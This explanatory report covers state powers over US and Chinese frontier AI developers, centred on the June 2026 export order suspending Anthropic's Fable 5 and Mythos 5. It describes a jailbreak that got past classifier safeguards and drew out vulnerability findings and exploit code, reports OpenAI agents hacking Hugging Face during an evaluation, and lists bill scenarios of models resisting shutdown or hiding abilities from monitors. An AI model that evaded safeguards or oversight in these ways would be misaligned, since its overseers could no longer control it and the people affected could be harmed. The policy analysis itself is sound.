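# How the United States and China could control advanced AI through law, hacking and surveillance

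## What governments want from AI developers, and the powers they hold

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Nearly all are based in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI). Most belong to private shareholders, and neither government owns its leading developers. But both governments can find out what these companies are doing, influence what they build and sometimes shut down a product. Many of the laws they use predate the AI industry, and some of their methods are forms of espionage.

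Much of governments' recent interest in advanced AI comes from computer security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a preview of its most advanced model, Mythos, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. A state can want such a model for its own spies and fear anyone else having it, and the US government seems to have done both in June 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and in the same month the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it.

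### What a developer has

An AI developer's most portable asset is the model itself, which consists mainly of *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model with openly published weights, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, which engineers call parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial hard drive. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear capability because weights can spread around the world within hours.

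Producing a model's weights is much harder. It takes a *training run*, a long computation on many chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule, since rescinded by its successor, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while fifty thousand such chips would take about 23 days. Developers therefore need data centres, which are large buildings full of chips with a large power supply. A government can locate these buildings, license them or cut off their supplies. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent.

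Someone who stole a model's weights would still lack the code, the records of failed experiments and the judgement that go into training a successor. Much of that knowledge is in the heads of staff, who take it with them when they change jobs or countries. Woodward and Rogoyski think this movement of staff can make controls on the technology largely ineffective over time.

Developers also hold records of who their customers are, what they typed, and which files and code they uploaded. These records can matter to an intelligence service. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The running service is also valuable in itself because other companies build it into their work. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, some of its business customers had to stop mid-task.

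### See, take, direct, stop

Governments pursue four aims with regard to these assets, and four short verbs will do for them.

Governments want to *see* what developers are working on and what their models can do. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required companies training large models to share their safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. Fortune (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026 President Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. According to the legal journal Lawfare, the administration's recent signals suggest that officials who had favoured limited intervention now want to understand the models.

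To *take* a model is to gain possession of it. Theft is the clearest example, since an intruder who copies the weights from a developer's servers can run the model as well as the developer can, given the hardware. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that developers may need a government's help to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Providing that help gives the government some leverage over the developers.

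To *direct* is to have a say in what a developer builds or supplies, as when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in early 2026 to drop two limits on the military use of Claude. To *stop* is to halt the work or the product. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

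A power that serves one of these aims may be useless for another. The licence requirement stopped a service within days but did not give the government a copy of the weights. Stealing the weights gives a government the model but does not stop the developer from selling it or training the next one. A wiretap gives officials information, but they need another power to act on it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew a related distinction, which Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI. A state at the hub of a global network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). These effects correspond to stopping and seeing, and a state that wants to take or direct needs deeper access to the company.

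### Orders, surveillance and hacking

Legal orders and licences work openly, or at least with the company's knowledge. An official tells the company to hand over data, supply a customer or seek permission before a sale, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys. Because the company knows about the order, it can contest it if the courts will hear the case. The weakness of these powers is that a state can give orders only to companies and people within its jurisdiction, or to those that depend on something it controls, such as advanced chips.

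Surveillance collects information from messages in transit, stored customer records, and outward signs such as a data centre's electricity use or its appearance in satellite pictures. Some surveillance depends on a legal order to a communications provider, so it overlaps with the first family. These orders often ban the provider from telling the customer, so a developer may never learn that a government has read its correspondence.

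Hacking, which means entering a computer system without the operator's permission, is an obvious way to get a foreign developer's secrets because it doesn't require jurisdiction. The Chinese government has no practical way to enforce a disclosure order in San Francisco, and the US government has little hope of enforcing a subpoena in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its offices. An intruder can read files, copy model weights and perhaps sabotage a training run, but would find it much harder to make a company build something to order.

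Governments also simply ask. Developers often agree, partly because they know which orders could follow.

The bodies that hold these powers are spread across each state.

| Country | Body | What it does that bears on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| US | Department of Commerce | Runs export controls and tests models by agreement with developers |
| US | Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) | Buys models for military use and can bar suppliers from specified defence work |
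| US | National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and helps protect government systems |
| US | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates espionage and trade-secret theft, with warrants and other demands for data |
| US | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Rules, mostly in secret, on government applications for foreign-intelligence surveillance |
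| China | Ministry of State Security | Handles counter-espionage at home and spying abroad, including by hacking |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Regulates online content and data, and registers public generative AI services |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Licenses telecommunications and sets industrial policy and technical standards |
| China | Ministry of Commerce | Administers export controls on goods and technology |
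| China | Party committees | Carry Communist Party policy into companies from the inside |

### Control without ownership

A government could in principle replace this patchwork with ownership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would eventually bring frontier research into a state project like the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought this unlikely. They expected the government to increase its control over private developers through many separate measures, without taking ownership, a process they called soft nationalization.

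Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to want more control over American AI companies as their models improve. The government treats technological superiority over its rivals as a priority, and these companies lead the field and will probably be among the first to build AI with large military and economic effects. Full nationalization would be expensive. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when Cheng and Katzke wrote, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. A takeover would also invite a legal fight and remove the competition that most American policymakers credit for the companies' lead. Powers short of nationalization would probably satisfy the government's security concerns.

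They listed thirteen sets of such levers, each running from mild to severe. For training runs, the mildest measure is a duty to report large ones, followed by prior approval, licensing and finally a ban. The list also includes shareholdings, from a minority stake to full acquisition, which they regarded as a last resort. They said that they were forecasting these measures, not recommending them. Readers complained that the label made ordinary oversight sound like expropriation, and one of the pair conceded that this was true for many of the monitoring measures.

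The forecast has held up well so far on the main question. The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States, and expects it to advance from visibility to conditional permission and then to government-directed capacity and classified development, with seizure reserved for a crisis. For China it prefers the term "state steering". Beijing has less reason to seize a private laboratory because it already has many ways to make one serve national ends, and a takeover could drive away the engineers who make it valuable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds another route to state control, in which a state project that monopolised the necessary chips could amount to a ban on private frontier training, even if every company stayed in private hands.

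Cheng and Katzke may have overrated the American government's reluctance to own companies. By November 2026 it held stakes in 40, including 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, according to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. It could take stakes in AI developers next. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, notes that Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had both warmed to the idea, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately pitched it to officials. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes further and proposes turning both companies into government agencies. The law may be a stronger constraint than political reluctance. Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think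 tank, endorses the view that a forced transfer on that scale would probably breach the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation.

Control without ownership also has critics. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that American officials have largely given up on passing laws and instead use whatever existing power is handiest, even if it fits badly. His example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The department could have cancelled the contract and written a new procurement clause. Instead, it treated an American company as it would treat one from a foreign adversary, and investors concluded that the state might ruin a firm for refusing its terms. Woodward and Rogoyski have a similar complaint about the June 2026 licence order, for which the government published no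 criteria.

This is a serious objection to soft nationalization as a way of governing, but it does not show that ownership would solve the problem, because a government can also act arbitrarily as a shareholder. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns of the opposite risk, that companies may welcome a small public stake as a way to buy off regulators. It argues that no stake should give a company immunity from antitrust, liability or safety rules.

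R Street rejects every form of nationalization, from the profit-sharing "partnerships" it calls "soft" nationalization to outright state ownership. It argues that markets reveal which ideas work, while officials protect the firms they already supervise. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, whose chairman, Alfred Kahn, found it so captured by the airlines that he worked to abolish it. R Street also fears that officials with power over AI companies would use it to shape the models' output. The airline case is good evidence against state control of prices and market entry, but it is less relevant to the theft of model weights. RAND's finding suggests that a developer on its own may be unable to prevent that theft.

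### Power on paper and power in use

Woodward and Rogoyski write of governments having both "the legal power and the political will" to decide who may use frontier models. A government can have one without the other, and it also needs the practical capacity to use its powers.

The June 2026 order rested on a 2018 export control statute, but the government's readiness to apply it to a running AI service was new. Officials wanted to keep foreigners out but had only crude means of doing so, and the resulting worldwide shutdown also hit American customers. In the 1990s, Washington had clear legal power to restrict exports of strong encryption but could not make the restriction work, because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. By 2000 it had dismantled most of the controls. China has a different difficulty, because Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington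 can, but according to the Cairo Review, an order to cooperate does not produce a frontier model.

Threats can also work when the government lacks the legal power to carry them out. During the dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would bar all military contractors from doing any business with the company. Ball thinks he "almost surely lacks" that power, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* found no basis for the demand in either of the relevant statutes. Several defence contractors began moving to other AI suppliers anyway.

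A power can have effects even when it isn't used. In 2000 the United States stopped degrading the civilian signal of its GPS satellites but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though allied with the United States for decades, still built its own system, Galileo, and China built BeiDou.

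## Blocking access to a model: US export controls and secrecy orders

Congress wrote export control law mainly for goods, software and technical know-how. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic applied that law to a running AI service. The legal basis was doubtful, but the order took effect within hours, and the government lifted it before any court ruled on it.

### Listed items, licences and letters

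The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department control over exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that a foreign military or spy agency could also use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations. Most American exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and how they will use it.

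BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number that exporters look up to see which countries they need a licence to export to. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights would have added them to the list. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it objects to the likely user or use.

Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an employee of an AI developer in San Francisco shares controlled source code with a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the company has made an export to China and may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to releases to American citizens or lawful permanent residents. AI companies recruit heavily abroad, so a strict control on a model could bar some of a company's researchers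 from working on it.

A new published rule can take months. BIS can act much faster by sending one company a confidential *is-informed letter*, which immediately requires it to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules can face up to twenty years in prison.

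### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who evaded them would probably still get nothing dangerous.

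A *jailbreak* is a way to get past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

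Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, soon found a narrower one. Their report reached the government, and on Friday 12 June officials called Anthropic. They asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details, according to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

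From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

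The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and left its other models running.

The two sides disagree about what led to this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A senior official complained to Fox Business about the company's "recklessness" and claimed its staff had said that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said that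 executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

The technical dispute matters more. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model found a number of vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

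These results deserve some caution because Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But they are specific, and outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test on the same public models. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could immediately get elsewhere. Officials may have worried more broadly that skilled users could go further with a technique that had got past the classifiers once. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they could.

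Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. The company trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and let the company's own foreign staff use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention releasing Fable 5. He also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

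The government may have had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Limiting access to a list of approved recipients would address that worry in a way that a better classifier would not.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after his first letter, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. He wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic promised officials wider early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for government research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, but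 the government's use of a power to block a product had still brought it more insight into future ones.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model with strong hacking abilities could reasonably qualify, but the same section requires a process for identifying such technologies that includes interagency review and public notice. In a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps and, if not, why he thought he could skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

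The other provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis. The difficulty is that the order covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so a Canadian accountant needed a licence as much as a Chinese military hacker did. Mayer Brown calls this use of the provision "without precedent".

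Even if these provisions applied, Commerce would have to show that letting someone use a model amounts to exporting it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might want to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running service.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and a company that sent them abroad would be exporting something in the ordinary sense. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

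Access is much harder to fit into the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. When someone asks Fable 5 a question, the model computes a reply in a data centre, and the user receives only that reply, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release.

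BIS itself took this view of other software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under export control, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have that authority. The bill is at most weak evidence of this, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

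Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's ability this way, access might be nearly as good as a copy. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and others use distillation.

Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a release, and compares the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a patient engineer can reverse engineer object code into source code.

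This is a convincing reading of the regulations but a less convincing description of the risk. Reverse engineering a program is slow and inefficient, while Anthropic says that competitors have already extracted abilities from its models by systematically questioning them. That is a good reason for Congress to change the rule, but it doesn't extend the existing one. The object-code exclusion also applies only to foreigners inside the United States, so a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting it. However, a user in Paris who types a question into Fable 5 does not receive the object code.

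The government could also treat the models' answers as technology. The regulations define technology partly as information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help a foreign adversary carry out a cyberattack. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick named the two models in his order and did not mention any class of answers, or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. The theory would also justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed jailbreak.

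Anthropic had a possible defence in the exception for published software, which exempts widely distributed programs from the regulations. Harvard Law Review calls this "a plausible out", but it looks weaker than that because Anthropic had offered the public a service and kept the model on its own servers. It would be hard to argue both that users never receive the model and that Anthropic has published it. The exception would fit Mythos 5 even less well, because only a few partners had it.

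On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein judged the government's legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But he doubted that remote use of a model is an export. The letter's wording made the government's position harder to defend, because Lutnick claimed control over all foreign access and based that claim on a military intelligence rule. Commerce can probably control the export of weights, and perhaps some kinds of answers, but its authority to block ordinary use by foreigners is doubtful.

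### Why no court decided the question

A company challenging a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from this review. A company can still argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but these claims are usually harder to win, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

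Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion is an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform around Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute and the emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026).

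A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. It remains unsettled whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", which is what Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the suit had been about (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

Export cases can easily end this way, because federal courts decide only live disputes. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, the plaintiffs challenged export controls on files for 3D-printed guns. The government argued that the claims were moot because the agency no longer regulated those files. Commerce may therefore be able to impose an order, obtain concessions and withdraw it before a judge rules. There is no evidence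 that it planned this with Anthropic, but Anthropic's letter produced no precedent that the next developer to receive one could use.

### Emergency economic powers

The president could also restrict access to a model under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After declaring a national emergency over a serious threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most US sanctions under the act.

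In some ways IEEPA would suit an AI service better than export control law does. Sanctions can cover services, so officials would not need to show that technology had been transferred, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The government could also build on an existing emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which concerns foreign threats to American information technology. But according to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis for the Anthropic order. The 2019 declaration addressed imports and particular foreign adversaries, whereas Lutnick restricted exports to everyone. The sanctions system also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

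IEEPA has another limit that the export statute lacks. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 this exception helped TikTok persuade a federal judge to block the first Trump administration's attempt to remove its app from American app stores. Legion raised a similar argument about Fable 5. An AI company would have some trouble with this argument, because the Treasury has long read the exception as covering only material that already exists, and a model writes its answer after the user asks for it. A court might well find that distinction artificial, but none has yet had to decide.

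### Older secrecy powers

The US government can also stop people inside the country from disclosing inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications. If they conclude that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. Several thousand orders are in force. They would cover few of an AI developer's most valuable secrets, because the system depends on patent applications and companies generally keep their model weights and training methods to themselves.

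The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, goes further by restricting information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A new bomb design worked out by a model might also be restricted. But no comparable category exists for AI research, and Congress would have to create one before officials could treat a new training method the same way.

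It is unclear how much of this would survive in court. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written without access to classified files. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and no appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

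The most useful precedent for AI companies concerns encryption. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rule that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. The trial judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional. It objected in particular that officials had no clear criteria and that applicants could not get prompt court review. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules first. In 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it did not say that licensing was always unlawful.

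These rulings would help a developer that wanted to publish its training code, since programmers read and write such code to exchange ideas. They would help less with weights, which people don't write by hand and can't read as an argument or explanation. A model's answers look more like speech, and people who lost access to Fable 5 could argue that the government had stopped them from receiving information. The Ninth Circuit panel's complaint about unlimited discretion also applies well to Lutnick's first letter. But the panel's opinion is not binding, and a court could find that the order regulated a commercial tool and affected speech only incidentally.

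### The missing standard and the AI Kill Switch Act

Critics of the June order have mostly accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had said so itself, and days before the letter Amodei had published an essay calling for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Anthropic objected that Commerce had followed no transparent process grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and thinks Congress must set the rules if the government is going to block and restore access to frontier models.

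Without a published standard, other developers could not tell whether Commerce would restrict their models next. The four House members asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether Commerce had tested other models in the same way, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so some observers suspected a grudge. Commerce may have had good technical reasons for singling the company out, but without stated criteria it could not show this convincingly. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking",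 CyberScoop reported.

In the government's defence, a fixed standard can be too slow or too narrow for a model whose abilities nobody has fully measured. A Commerce spokesman said the department had dealt with its concerns in just two weeks. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knew which technical features worried it, it could keep some of that speed by placing such models in the control list's temporary category for newly identified items, which would let every developer read the same threshold.

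Members of Congress have proposed broader replacements. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who signed the June letter to Lutnick, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would apply to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. The department could adjust both definitions.

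These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from answering or shut it down altogether. The department could order such steps after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Covered incidents would also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The department would have to keep its response proportionate and report it to Congress.

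A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill would clearly improve on the June letter by listing the grounds for an order and giving the company a definite route to court. But it probably wouldn't have covered the Fable 5 case, in which Amazon's researchers had shown that people could misuse the model. The bill deals mainly with models that escape control or cause unintended harm, and it applies only after an incident. It also excludes events during structured testing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hacked another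 company, Hugging Face, in July. This happened during a security evaluation, so the bill might not cover even that break-in. The bill also wouldn't repeal Commerce's existing powers, so Lutnick could still send another is-informed letter.

A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would leave the power with the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had also signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", so officials could act before any harm occurred. That is closer to what the government said it was doing in June, although much would depend on how officials and judges interpreted "imminent".

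Neither approach had become law by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

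## Forcing a company to supply the military, or shutting it out

When the US military wants an AI model, it usually buys access like any other customer. If the developer refuses its terms, officials can try to force a sale under the Defense Production Act, or they can use supply-chain law to exclude the developer from military work and make other contractors stop using its products in that work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both at one meeting in February 2026. He then excluded the company under two statutes. Federal courts have since struck down one exclusion and upheld the other.

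### Priority orders and allocations

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, so that the military could get what it needed from American factories. Section 101 lets the president require a company to carry out defence contracts ahead of its other work. An official puts a priority rating on an order. The company normally has to accept the order and deliver on time, even if other customers must wait, and it passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, most of which are routine. If a company delays other deliveries to comply, the act gives it a defence against customers who sue.

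A rated order for an AI service would put the military ahead of other customers for something the developer already sells. When chips are scarce, the developer might have to take computing power from those customers or from its own next training run. Officials could also place the order with the cloud company that rents chips to the developer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, treats the power to issue rated orders as well established, including for software.

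Section 101 also lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers appropriate. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. In the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used these powers to redirect medical supplies. But presidents have rarely used allocation since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to rule on its limits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, thinks the language is so broad that it resembles what government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

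But the president can't use the act's allocation power, in section 101, to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough of it without serious disruption.

A person who wilfully disobeys an order can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Getting a suspension can take only days.

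### Information demands and the 2023 order

Section 705 of the act lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when he needs them to administer the act. The Commerce Department has mostly used this power to survey industries that the military depends on.

In October 2023 President Biden based his executive order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, on this power. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training runs, their safety-test results and how they protected the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their size and location. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

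Republicans had attacked the order as overreach, and their argument was reasonable, since a general safety-reporting scheme does not obviously help anyone administer a law about military supplies. The Biden administration answered that the government had to know what these models could do and whether the country's defence could rely on them. No court settled the question. Trump revoked the order but left section 705 in place, so a later president could demand similar reports.

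Most of the act is temporary. Congress has extended it many times, and when Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the latest extension ran through September of that year. A rated order after that date would require another extension. Under the text of section 705, however, the president can still demand information for two years after the act lapses.

### The same model without the limits

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth warned that he might use the act to make the company supply its services without those limits. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, points out that the legality depends on whether officials wanted the existing model under new contract terms or a different model that Anthropic would have to train.

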